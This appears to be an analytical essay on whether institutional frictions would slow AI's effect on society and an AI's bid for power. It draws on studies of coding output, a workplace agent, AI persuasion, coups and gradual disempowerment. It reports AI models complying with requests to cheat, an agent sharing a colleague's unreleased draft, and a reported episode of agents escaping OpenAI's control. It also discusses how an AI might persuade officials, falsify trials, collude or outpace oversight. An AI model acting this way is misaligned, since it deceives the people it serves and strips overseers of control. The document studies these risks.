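Electric power is the standard example of such a delay. Many early factories replaced their steam engine with one big electric motor but kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. This saved little. The large gains came after owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work, often in a new building.

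In November 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor joined Rishi Bommasani in launching the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL). In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take AI's power to transform society seriously and expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit that transformation more than AI's abilities will. They disagree both with people who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle and with people who want to keep institutions as they are. For example, if drug trials take years, they would ask how to make testing faster.

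Kapoor and colleagues count many heads of AI companies among those who ignore the obstacles, and point to a prediction that AI will compress a century of progress into a few years. The prediction comes from "Machines of Loving Grace", a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. But Amodei's essay has its own list of things that intelligence can't simply overcome:

- Cells, machines and people take time to respond.
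- Some questions need data that nobody has collected.
- Some systems are too chaotic to predict.
- Laws, habits and governments restrict what anyone may do.
- The laws of physics are absolute.

Amodei expected AI to find ways around most of these limits over time, and thought it could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. For example, AI could shorten drug trials by designing more effective drugs. In Amodei's view, trials are slow largely because most new drugs work only slightly, so researchers need many patients to tell a small benefit from chance. As a rule of thumb, a drug with three times the effect needs a ninth as many patients. Regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccines within a year, partly because they worked so well.

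Both sides accept that institutions slow things down, but they disagree about how much of the delay will remain once AI is very capable. The evidence so far comes mostly from offices, especially at software companies.

### More code than anyone can check

Programmers took up AI early, and their tools record every change they make. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests (proposed changes to the company's code). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026.

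The company reached the target in the tenth month, when the average developer made 44 pull requests, up from 21 a month in early 2025. The order itself had very little effect. Developers' output rose by about 12 per cent when they started using AI, and by about half after months of use. The rest of the doubling came in early 2026 among both users and non-users, and He and colleagues could not tell how much of it AI had caused.

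The gains were also uneven. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output and light users gained nothing, although the most productive people may have used AI more. Output rose by 44 per cent in code repositories started since 2022 and by 12 per cent in older ones, an increase small enough that it could be due to chance.

A colleague normally checks each pull request before it becomes part of the product. The company's total number of pull requests tripled, but the number of reviewers rose by only half. The table applies He and colleagues' reported percentages to a company that used to make 100 changes.

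| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All proposed changes | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed it and wrote comments | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

Each reviewer wrote comments on about as many changes as before. The company handled the rest by letting people approve more changes without comment and by using software to review them. The share of changes that an AI reviewer checked rose from about 19 to about 84 per cent. AI-written changes that a person reviewed took about 20 per cent longer from first review to approval than other changes of similar size.

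Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes afterwards, which is good evidence that quality did not suddenly fall. It is weaker evidence against slow damage, such as a growing body of code that nobody in the company understands. He and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound because the company was an unusually favourable place to try AI, with no limit on spending and managers keen to see it work.

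Turning a merged change into a product that people use takes further work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The developers saved 40 per cent more changes with AI that completed their lines of code, 140 per cent more when they added AI agents that worked alongside them, and 180 per cent more with agents that worked alone. According to MIT Sloan, this led to only 50 per cent more projects and 30 per cent more software releases.

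Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to weak links, meaning that a release also needs human work, which AI did not speed up nearly as much. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, where 0 means that neither can replace the other at all and higher values mean that they are more interchangeable.

Suppose that releases depend equally on coding and on human work such as deciding what to build. If coding becomes *a* times as productive and the human work *h* times, an elasticity of 0.25 means that releases multiply by

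1 / ∛((1/*a*³ + 1/*h*³)/2)

| Coding (*a*) | Human work (*h*) | Increase in releases |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 times as productive | Unchanged | 24% |
| Instant and free | Unchanged | 26% |
| 2.8 times as productive | Twice as productive | 127% |

Once coding is fast, making it even faster achieves almost nothing, but a modest improvement in the human steps has a large effect. An organisation that also automated those steps could therefore speed up abruptly after years of disappointing results.

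The count of releases probably understates the gain, since each release may now contain more new features than before. Demirer and colleagues also found moderately more new apps in four app marketplaces, but no increase in total use. People have only so much time for apps, so this limit has little to do with organisation and would not hold back an AI that wrote software for its own purposes.

### An AI colleague on twenty teams

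Programming tools leave most dealings with colleagues to the programmer. In a more ambitious test, Google researchers added an AI agent, called Team Agent, to more than 20 teams in a large technology company for five months. Team Agent had its own account and could act without being asked. Each team could give it the same access to chats, files and bug lists as a human colleague. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 17 people who worked with it.

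Team Agent removed some ordinary frictions. One engineer had posted a design document that got lost in the team's chat. A month later, a technical lead asked about the design, Team Agent found the document, and the lead approved it. Team Agent also found a fault in a way that one participant thought no human would have tried. In a channel with 1,500 members, it suggested that two people who were dominating the conversation move to a side thread.

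Team Agent made its worst mistakes over things that everyone else on the team took for granted. It tagged one team's vice-president in 16 bug reports, apparently because it could detect that the vice-president belonged to the organisation but not that such reports were someone else's job. When a colleague asked how a poster was coming along, Team Agent posted a link to the unfinished draft, which its maker had not wanted anyone to see yet. The agent had permission to open the file because it was in the team's folder, but it did not distinguish this from permission to share it.

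It also treated every file as current. It presented old notes and abandoned ideas as facts, and reported differences between successive drafts as errors. One team arrived in the morning to find many comments saying that documents were wrong or out of date, and several developers lost working time dealing with them.

Some of these faults look easy to fix. An instruction not to tag executives would have stopped Team Agent from tagging the vice-president. Discretion is harder, and one participant pointed out that even engineers disagree about what they may share outside the team. To protect privacy, the developers kept one-to-one chats out of Team Agent's memory for the group, so it could not use confidences the way a good project manager does all the time. If an engineer admits privately that a part will be late, the manager can move the deadline without telling the group why.

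The agent's presence changed how people behaved. When it responded to a request for help, colleagues who saw the response sometimes assumed the problem was being handled and said nothing, even when the agent was not helping. After it sent people private messages about the tone of their jokes, one participant felt a need to be positive all the time. Others moved sensitive conversations, such as those about hiring, to chats the agent could not read. An AI that depends on what staff write down may therefore learn less if it intervenes more often.

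The evidence is 17 people's accounts of one system, Team Agent, and nobody measured whether the teams got more done. Its developers deliberately made it more forward than most workplace AI to find out what people would tolerate. People who had chosen to experiment with it were patient with its mistakes, while those who felt forced to use it were not. Several participants wanted it to earn autonomy gradually, as a new employee would.

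In *The Organizational AI Gap*, Mollick (2026) describes a similar problem with Claude Tag, Anthropic's AI colleague, which his team uses. Nobody has settled whether it is an assistant, an equal or a coordinator, so it takes orders from everyone. Mollick suspects that power over such an AI may go to whoever works hardest to convince it. Tests in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) give some support to this worry. Leading models nearly always refused unsafe shortcuts, but in negotiations they accepted a pushy teammate's weaker offer 81 per cent of the time.

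### Easy tasks in difficult places

*Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) explains Team Agent's mistakes by separating two kinds of difficulty. Technical difficulty is what remains when a worker already has the goal, the information and the authority to act. Organisational difficulty comes from having to get those things from other people. An AI may handle one better than the other, so it may be able to trace an obscure software fault but fail to work out whom to tell about it.

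In their example, two companies have merged, and someone in human resources must work out the date from which each employee's service counts. The calculation may be trivial, but the answer could depend on a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant, a benefits administrator and some former employees. Some of these sources may contradict each other, and some of the information may be confidential. With a deadline approaching, it also matters whom the HR worker asks first.

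Barres and colleagues then checked whether the tests that AI developers and researchers care about most include this kind of difficulty. To look for six conditions that make work in an organisation hard, they had an AI model read the paper or web page describing each of 522 prominent benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI models.

| Condition | What the worker has to deal with | Benchmarks whose designers claim to include it |
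|---|---|---|
| Interdependence | Work that depends on other people's work | 19 |
| Information | Facts that are scattered, contradictory or unwritten | 66 |
| Authority | Decisions that belong to somebody else | 27 |
| Timing | Deadlines, waiting and the order of steps | 34 |
| Incentives | People who want different things | 44 |
| Change | Circumstances that shift during the work | 45 |

Designers claimed that 118 benchmarks, or 23 per cent, included at least one of the six. Only 81 benchmarks have a separate result for any of them. The versions included are often mild. "Authority" always means formal authority, frequently a written policy the AI has to follow, whereas real employees also have to know whose informal approval matters. Only four benchmarks require knowledge that a colleague holds, and only two involve tacit knowledge.

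This count shows that high test scores are weak evidence of how well AI handles an organisation. AI may still handle organisations well, since it could have abilities that the tests don't measure. One of the few direct comparisons comes from an earlier customer-service benchmark that Barres helped to design. AI agents succeeded substantially less often when they had to guide a user through the steps than when they took every step themselves.

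The gap in testing may not last. Only one of the 49 benchmarks in the sample from before 2023 was presented as covering an organisational condition, compared with 42 of the 129 from 2026. Developers tend to improve what they can measure, so better tests would probably lead to AI that understands organisations better. But Barres and colleagues expect the difficulty to persist, because capable AI agents with different information and roles would still have to work out who knows what and who may decide.

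### Three people doing the work of a department

Executives at a manufacturer, a software firm, a consultancy and a bank have told Mollick much the same story. In almost every company, a few teams of two or three people have become ten to a hundred times more productive than they were a year ago. These teams finish projects that used to take dozens of people months, and in doing so get in the way of the legal, marketing, engineering and sales departments. Mollick reports brutal infighting and no general rise in the companies' productivity.

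These are executives' impressions of their best teams, so the multiples may well be too high. But even a very large gain within a team can speed up the whole project by much less. Suppose a project used to take 52 weeks of work and then eight weeks of legal checks, 60 weeks in all. If AI cuts the work to one week and the legal checks still take eight, the project takes nine weeks. It is less than seven times as fast, although the team works 52 times as fast. If the team then starts a new project every week, projects will soon queue for legal checks.

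Mollick blames much of the trouble on "single-player" AI, which helps one person at a time. If a company gives each of its 10,000 employees a private account with a powerful AI, nothing makes their work fit together any better than before. In terms of Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's cafés, every manager has become more productive but the gain from coordination has stayed the same.

Other executives have had similar trouble. In *AI's anti-change agents*, Peck (2026) recounts attending a private dinner where one guest described inheriting a $10 million AI bill with no clear explanation of what the spending had achieved. A consultant told Peck that companies that might be liable for an AI agent's mistakes are stopping the activity. Banks, for example, fear having to pay when an agent buys something the customer did not want. In the documents for its stock market listing, Anthropic names "natural resistance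 to change within organizations" as an obstacle to its growth.

Peck also cites the economist Torsten Slok, who found that revenue per worker and profit margins have stayed flat at large American companies outside the biggest technology firms. Slok concludes that AI has brought those companies no financial return. Margins are a poor measure of AI's effect, since competition can force companies to pass savings on to customers, but the figures suggest that AI had not yet transformed the typical large company.

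### Slow adoption and deliberate resistance

Almost nobody in these cases was trying to stop the AI. The software company's managers wanted it to succeed, and every member of Team Agent's teams had agreed in writing to the AI's introduction. AI still ran into reviewers short of time, unwritten rules and departments with their own concerns. An AI with its own aims would meet the same obstacles, and many people would deliberately resist once they realised what it was doing. In this respect, the delays researchers have measured are probably shorter than those a hostile AI would face.

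But some delays exist only because AI is a tool that people must choose to use. Light users at the software company gained nothing because they rarely asked the AI to do anything, whereas an AI pursuing its own plan would not need to be asked. It also might not be deterred by the risk of lawsuits, as a bank is. Amodei's list has the same limitation, because the laws and habits on it slow down an AI that respects them. Amodei acknowledged that an AI with bad aims is a separate problem. Such an AI might run a drug trial in secret or falsify one, although it would still have to wait for the patients' bodies to respond.

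An AI that acted on its own initiative would still need to understand the institution. Qadri and colleagues found that Team Agent's freedom to act unasked led to both its greatest successes and its most damaging mistakes. An AI that annoyed a vice-president 16 times while secretly trying to gain influence would draw attention to itself. To avoid this, it would need considerably better social judgement than the workplace agents of 2026, and AI developers are now trying to improve that judgement.

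Early delays can also be a poor guide to later ones. He and colleagues saw output keep rising as developers got more practice, so a study that stopped after the first few weeks would have found an increase of about 12 per cent. Nixon, Choi and colleagues (*Out of sync*, 2026) saw a similar change in a university course where 17 student teams each worked with an AI teammate over five weeks. Some teams had an AI that encouraged quieter members, and others had one that challenged the group's ideas. The teams with the encouraging AI rated their collaboration lower at first and higher by the end. A short student exercise is weak evidence about workplaces, but it suggests that first impressions of an AI colleague may not last.

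The developer studies also used data from spring 2026 or earlier, and AI has improved a great deal since then. Better AI may learn which approvals a project needs, but it will not shorten every delay, because customers' time will still be limited.

The change in code review may be more informative than the average gain in output. The company had a rule of thumb that people check each other's work, and 89 per cent of changes got a human review in early 2025. When the volume of work tripled, managers let that share fall to 68 per cent and used more AI to check the rest, rather than slow the AI to the reviewers' pace. They had sensible reasons and found no sudden drop in quality. But owners have a reason to remove any human step that slows down a profitable AI, which matters for anyone who relies on such steps as a safeguard.

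One software company doubled its measured output in ten months, so a forecast of decades looks too long for software companies that are willing to adopt AI. It may still be right for hospitals, courts and ministries, where mistakes are harder to reverse and staff have more power to refuse. Economy-wide figures combine both kinds of organisation.

Such averages would matter less to an AI that could choose where to work. To get money or computing power, it could deal only with the few firms that changed fastest. It would have much less choice if its plan depended on one particular institution, such as a country's army or electricity regulator.

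## Can an AI win over or replace the people it depends on?

An AI that needed a particular army or regulator would have to deal with the people who work there. It could try to win them over, and it would have some advantages over a human lobbyist because it could talk to each person separately, come back after every refusal and approach several departments on the same day. Their employers might also replace some of them with AI systems, which would leave fewer people to win over.

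### How far AI can change minds

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 AI models on 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a model instructed to argue for it, and then rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and raised agreement by 9.4 points compared with a group who had no such conversation. Among people who had disagreed at first, agreement rose by 15.2 points.

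When Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models details such as the participant's age, politics and reasons for their view, the persuasive effect grew by less than half a point. Replying to the person seems to matter much more, since a conversation moved opinions 41 to 52 per cent further than a 200-word message by the same model. The models were most persuasive when instructed to fill the conversation with facts and evidence, but they also tended to make more false claims in the more persuasive set-ups. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, and about 30 per cent of its claims were inaccurate.

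AI also beats skilled people at written persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) paid several groups to compete with AI at changing strangers' views on British policy. One group was debaters, including four world champions. They helped choose the issues, spent about eight hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

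| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional charity canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's lead seems to come from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' pace and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. It would probably lose much of its lead in a spoken meeting, where nobody can take in arguments that fast.

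Most of the effect fades. In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of one model's effect remained after a month. In the contest with debaters, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 by the follow-up five to ten months later, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to an amount too small to detect.

An AI could repeat the conversation. Suppose each conversation moves a person by 10 points, and 40 per cent of any gain remains a month later. With monthly conversations, the total gain would eventually reach 10/(1 − 0.4), or about 17 points, after each one and fall to about 7 before the next. Repetition would then produce a lasting change, provided that later conversations worked as well as the first.

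The best test of patient persuasion so far found little effect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation with an AI that openly tried to change their minds. The covert arguments would have shifted the result of a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, which could be chance, while the single open conversation would have shifted it by 21 points.

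The covert chatbot seldom had a chance to bring up basic income. It mentioned the topic in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and four users in ten never saw it do so. But the lack of chances doesn't fully explain why it didn't persuade users more, because those whose habits gave it the most chances were no more persuaded than the rest. Users also rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased than the ordinary one and were less willing to go on using it.

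Velez and colleagues tested brief asides, so repeated open argument might still work. *Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset of people who discussed one topic with the same AI over four weeks, may help settle whether it does. People would still have to agree to the conversations, and in these experiments the researchers paid participants.

An AI working inside an institution would find openings to persuade people more easily, because they would sometimes raise the subject themselves, as when a purchasing officer asks it which supplier to choose. But the officer knows a lot about suppliers, and in the contests with human persuaders, the AI's lead was somewhat smaller when the listener knew the issue well.

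### From a changed mind to a changed institution

Institutions change when people act, and AI can persuade people to take some kinds of action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 14,779 British adults in which AI models urged people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. In the second experiment, a conversation with a model raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points.

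The approaches that changed opinions most did not win the most signatures. Presenting facts and evidence was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst way to get people to sign. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not already supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from existing supporters. An AI might therefore be good at getting its sympathisers to act, much as Cortés may have helped the Aztecs' enemies to rebel together, but there is less reason to think it could get its opponents to act.

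Signing a petition is also easy and safe, whereas an official who approves an unusual contract could lose her job over it. Even if officials were as easy to persuade as survey participants, the result would depend on how many had to agree. Suppose seven officials each have an independent 40 per cent chance of agreeing to a plan, and an AI raises that chance to 55 per cent.

| Chance that each official says yes | One yes is enough | A majority must say yes | All seven must say yes |
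|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 97% | 29% | 0.2% |
| 55% | 99.6% | 61% | 1.5% |

Trying many routes at once works well when an AI needs only one approval, such as a licence from any one of seven countries. Persuasion can greatly improve its chances of winning a majority vote. Persuasion helps little where every official has a veto, unless the AI can keep asking, and even repeated requests fail if one official is firmly opposed.

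Persuading people also doesn't change their interests, so waterworks staff who accepted the case for automation might still fight to keep their jobs. And institutions are often slow. The talks about Oakland's training scheme went on for nearly two years, and most of the effect of an early conversation would have worn off by then. An AI with money could also offer people jobs or payments, which these experiments did not test.

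### Soldiers who refuse

Replacing people would remove the need to persuade them. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that rulers have always needed many people's cooperation, and that AI could end this dependence. Even a dictator needs soldiers, police officers and clerks, and some of them may refuse an order. In August 1991, hardliners in the Soviet government sent troops into Moscow to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev. An elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, some soldiers changed sides, and the coup collapsed within three days.

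A leader whose soldiers and clerks were AI systems might not face such refusals. Davidson and colleagues worry about AI staff that obey an organisation's leaders even when the orders are illegal. They also worry about secret loyalties deliberately built into AI systems, and a small group keeping the most capable AI for itself.

People do seem to refuse to cheat more often than AI, at least when the stakes are low. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had participants write instructions for a human or AI agent who would report the results of die rolls, with higher reports earning more money. When the instructions asked for as much cheating as possible, about half of the human agents refused, although they had a financial reason to obey, while the AI models overwhelmingly complied. Explicit prohibitions made the models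 cheat less but usually didn't stop them. Lying about die rolls for a few cents is very different from firing on a crowd, and the models tested, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old.

People's ability to block an order can weaken long before AI replaces all of them. Suppose an illegal order has to pass through ten people, each with an even chance of refusing, and one refusal is enough to stop it. The order gets through about once in 1,000 attempts. If AI systems that always obey replace eight of the ten, it gets through once in four. In practice, refusals are not independent, because people watch what their colleagues do, and a leader can often replace someone who refuses, so even the original ten-person check is weaker than this calculation suggests.

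AI systems could be made to refuse as well. Anthropic's *Claude's constitution*, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, asks them not to help anyone seize power illegitimately, just as soldiers and officials have sometimes declined to help. If every copy of a model refused, the models might be a more reliable check than people, since a leader can usually find some people who will obey. But Anthropic says that some of its specialised models don't fully fit the constitution, and a government that disliked the rule could look for another supplier. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the document focuses on the dangers of centralised power and largely dismisses those of states too weak to coordinate.

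Davidson and colleagues mainly worry about people using AI to seize power. An AI with its own aims would benefit from the same change, because soldiers who might refuse a general might also refuse an AI. A commenter on the paper's Alignment Forum page argued that anyone who attempted such a coup would probably make it very easy for a disloyal AI to take power. The commenter also saw a completed coup as some evidence that the AI was loyal, since it would have been able to take over a country but handed it to the person giving the orders.

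### Institutions that stop needing people

People could also lose control without anyone attempting a coup. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that institutions serve people reasonably well because people influence them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because institutions depend on people for labour, taxes and soldiers. Pay for labour makes up around 60 per cent of American GDP, and consumer spending around 70 per cent, so an economy that ignored people today would have few workers and few customers.

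Suppose a government spends £10 billion on schools, which raises the output of future workers by £30 billion. If it collects 40 per cent of that in tax, it gets back £12 billion, so even a selfish government would pay for the schools. If AI did most of the work and schooling added only £5 billion to output, the government would get back £2 billion, and it would keep paying only if it cared about its citizens or they could still vote it out.

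Kulveit and colleagues compare this future to rentier states, whose governments get most of their income from sources such as oil. Such a government can tax its people lightly and pay the army and the elite to stay loyal, so it has less need to listen to anyone else. The comparison suggests a tendency with exceptions such as Norway, which has stayed democratic through half a century of oil wealth but was already a stable democracy when it found the oil.

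In the economy, the process would start with ordinary competition. A firm that lets AI make its decisions may undercut one that waits for managers, and it can use the profits to lobby for looser rules, which then let more firms do the same. Kulveit and colleagues expect those who resist to lose out to those who don't, even if no AI wants power. An AI that did want power might gain it just by doing its work well and waiting.

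Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts show society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. They include only feedback loops that make matters worse, whereas new technology has often provoked resistance that changed its course. Resistance could also begin early, because people act on what they expect. A bank can fail just because its customers expect it to and rush to withdraw their money. Similarly, workers who expected AI to make them powerless might organise well before it could do so.

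Resistance would have the best chance early on. Kulveit and colleagues point out that strikes lose their force when employers don't need the strikers, and that AI surveillance could help a government break up protests before they grow. Jedlička is probably right that people would fight back, but that doesn't show they would do so in time.

### Who would approve the replacement?

An AI can't take over a firm's work unless someone there agrees, but replacing staff requires far fewer agreements than working through them. A company of 10,000 people depends on all of them every day, and any of them can deliberately delay the work. A board can decide to replace most of them in a few meetings. It can also replace them one department at a time to save money, without anyone deciding that AI should run the company. The software company that let people review a smaller share of its code did so because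 of a backlog, without deciding how much control people should keep.

Such decisions can be hard to reverse once the former staff have found other work and their skills have faded. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that institutions will come to treat human judgement as an expensive delay, and that people will lose the ability to step back in as institutions bypass them. Sahoo's simulation reaches a point of no return after 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with safeguards. Sahoo chose the simulation's equations without using data from real institutions, so these figures can't be used to predict timing.

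Leaders have more reason to resist AI when it threatens their own positions than when it replaces their subordinates, so the top of a hierarchy may well be the last part that AI replaces. But a minister who kept her post could still lose power. If AI systems wrote every report she read and carried out every order she gave, she would depend on them at least as much as earlier leaders depended on their subordinates.

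Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that nearly all theories of good government assume that the people who oversee an institution can roughly follow what it does. Parliaments, courts and auditors normally provide separate checks, but all three could fail together if an AI were far more capable than any of them, because each depends on understanding it. Rost means an AI well beyond human level. With a less capable one, a minister could ask a rival company's AI to look for mistakes in the first AI's reports, although she would need some way to judge which AI was right.

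Laws can reserve certain decisions for people, for example by requiring a human judge, but they can't easily ensure that the judge thinks independently. A judge with 200 AI-drafted rulings to sign in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. Some existing laws even encourage replacing people with AI. Kulveit and colleagues note that employers must meet minimum wages, safety standards and social security contributions for human workers, but face few equivalent costs for AI systems.

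Competition could override all of these obstacles. Suppose human checks add 6 per cent to a firm's costs in an industry where the usual profit is 4 per cent. If rivals drop the checks and cut their prices to match, a firm that keeps them will lose money, however much its managers value human judgement. A law requiring every firm to keep the checks would solve the problem. But no authority above national governments can impose a similar rule on countries, so a country that kept people in charge of its armed forces might fear that a rival would not.

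Public institutions face less of this pressure, though. A national tax office has no competitors, and a court doesn't go bankrupt when it is slow. Such institutions may keep human staff long after most software companies have stopped, unless ministers decide that the savings are worth a fight with the unions. As long as they do, an AI that needed a court or a tax office would still have to work through people.

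### Conflicts that outlast the staff

Where AI replaces an institution's staff, the frictions those staff caused should weaken. An AI clerk would have no career reason to hide bad news, though its training could give it similar motives, and the AI in charge could inspect its records directly. How much friction remains would depend on how well the AI managers coordinated with each other.

Replacing staff with AI does much less to resolve conflicts between institutions. If AI systems had run every office involved in the Oakland hangar, they might have answered letters the same day and found the cheapest design within a week. But the airline and the federal agency would still have wanted different things from the project. Their AI negotiators might have found a compromise sooner, if one existed, or held out longer, since they don't get tired.

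The conflict could disappear if one AI secretly controlled both sides, or if two AIs agreed to cheat their owners. Each owner would have a strong reason to guard against that, for instance by buying AI from a different developer or keeping a few people who could say no. An AI that controlled only the airline would still have had to bargain with the port, the federal departments and the state of California, each of which could refuse for its own reasons.

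## Do the same frictions hamper the people who would have to stop an AI?

The refusals and delays that hold up an AI would also hold up anyone trying to stop it. Suppose an engineer at an electricity company suspects that the company's AI is secretly working against it. She has to convince a manager, who has to convince the board, which has to tell a regulator. The regulator may need a court order, and every other company that uses the same AI would have to decide whether to switch it off. According to the symmetry argument, the poor information and internal divisions that prevent an AI from using institutions well also prevent those institutions from stopping one quickly.

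Taken literally, the symmetry argument implies that frictions don't affect who wins. Suppose an AI needs ten months to take control of an industry, and people need six months to notice and stop it.

| | AI's plan | People's response | Who finishes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No frictions | 10 months | 6 months | People, by 4 months |
| Frictions double both times | 20 months | 12 months | People, by 8 months |
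| Frictions double only the AI's time | 20 months | 6 months | People, by 14 months |
| Frictions double only the response time | 10 months | 12 months | The AI, by 2 months |

If frictions slow the AI and the people trying to stop it in the same proportion, they delay the outcome but don't change who wins. They can change who wins only if they slow one side more than the other.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* expresses a related comparison as a gap,

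*G*(*t*) = *C*<sub>AI</sub>(*t*) − *C*<sub>control</sub>(*t*)

where *C*<sub>AI</sub> stands for what AI can do at a given time and *C*<sub>control</sub> for people's ability to understand, monitor and interrupt it. The gap widens whenever the first grows faster than the second. A widening gap may still be harmless if existing safeguards have room to spare, and a steady one may already be unsafe. Nobody has a scale for measuring either quantity, but there is some evidence of how quickly people respond when AI gives them something to deal with.

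### Finding out late

The public learned late that AI agents had gotten out of OpenAI's control in 2026. According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), the agents began breaking loose inside the company in May, were highly active online in June, and started breaking into other companies' systems in July. OpenAI disclosed the problem at the end of July, and outsiders learned in August that it was much worse than the first announcements had implied.

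Yudkowsky and his co-authors want to stop the development of superintelligence, so they have a reason to tell the story as a warning. The three months also include both the time it took to notice the agents and the time it took to tell anyone. The second delay is partly an agency problem, because the company that knows most about such an incident may also lose the most from publicity.

### Thousands of unpatched flaws

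In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its strongest models to find security flaws in software before attackers do. Anthropic also searches open-source software for flaws and reports them to the maintainers, who are often volunteers. Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for 2 November on its public dashboard.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
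| Possible flaws that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Flaws that those firms confirmed | 6,009 |
| Reports sent to maintainers, with or without a review | 5,087 |
| Reports that maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Flaws that maintainers patched | 629 |

The security firm VulnCheck found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, a list that accompanies the dashboard (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) adds that Anthropic had reported another 4,866 flaws to maintainers. Between early September and early November, total findings rose by 11,813 and the number marked as fixed rose by 15.

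According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), the two counts differ because the 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, while the 217 includes only those marked "fixed" in the ledger. The larger number is therefore a better guide to how much maintainers have repaired. KIberblick also notes that VulnCheck sells data about software flaws.

Even on the larger number, the backlog has grown. In May the dashboard showed 1,596 reports and 97 patches, according to a mailing-list post, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). The share patched has since doubled from 6 to 12 per cent, but the number of unpatched reports has tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,500. Maintainers patched roughly 100 a month over that period. At that rate they would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if no new reports arrived. It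 should take less time than that, because some reports are mistaken or repeat earlier findings.

The main bottleneck is human attention. Anthropic calls human review the "rate limiting step", and it has sent 3,225 of its reports to maintainers without the outside check, in some cases because the maintainers asked for everything. The maintainers, who are often volunteers, then have to check the reports themselves. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used project curl, rejected 19 of 34 reports, confirmed six as minor flaws and had nine still to assess. Exaggerated severity ratings also make it harder to decide what to fix first. In an analysis that KIberblick cites, Claude rated 91.5 per cent of flaws as critical or high in severity, while maintainers rated only 51.3 per cent that way.

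Companies that own their code have moved faster. In May, Anthropic reported that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had more than five times the usual number of patches, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Nobody can order the maintainers of 680 separate projects to drop other work, as a company can with its paid staff.

The ledger is only indirect evidence about stopping a hostile AI, because in this case AI was helping the defenders and hardly anyone had a reason to obstruct them. Slow patching has also done little known harm so far, since attackers have exploited only two of the 442 published flaws that VulnCheck traces to Anthropic. But the ledger shows that people can receive thousands of warnings and take months to act on most of them.

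### A six-week delay

People could also respond by slowing AI development until safety work catches up. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to do so. They pointed out that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

In September, Amodei made a similar case in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in its own research. He proposed that the law require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days.

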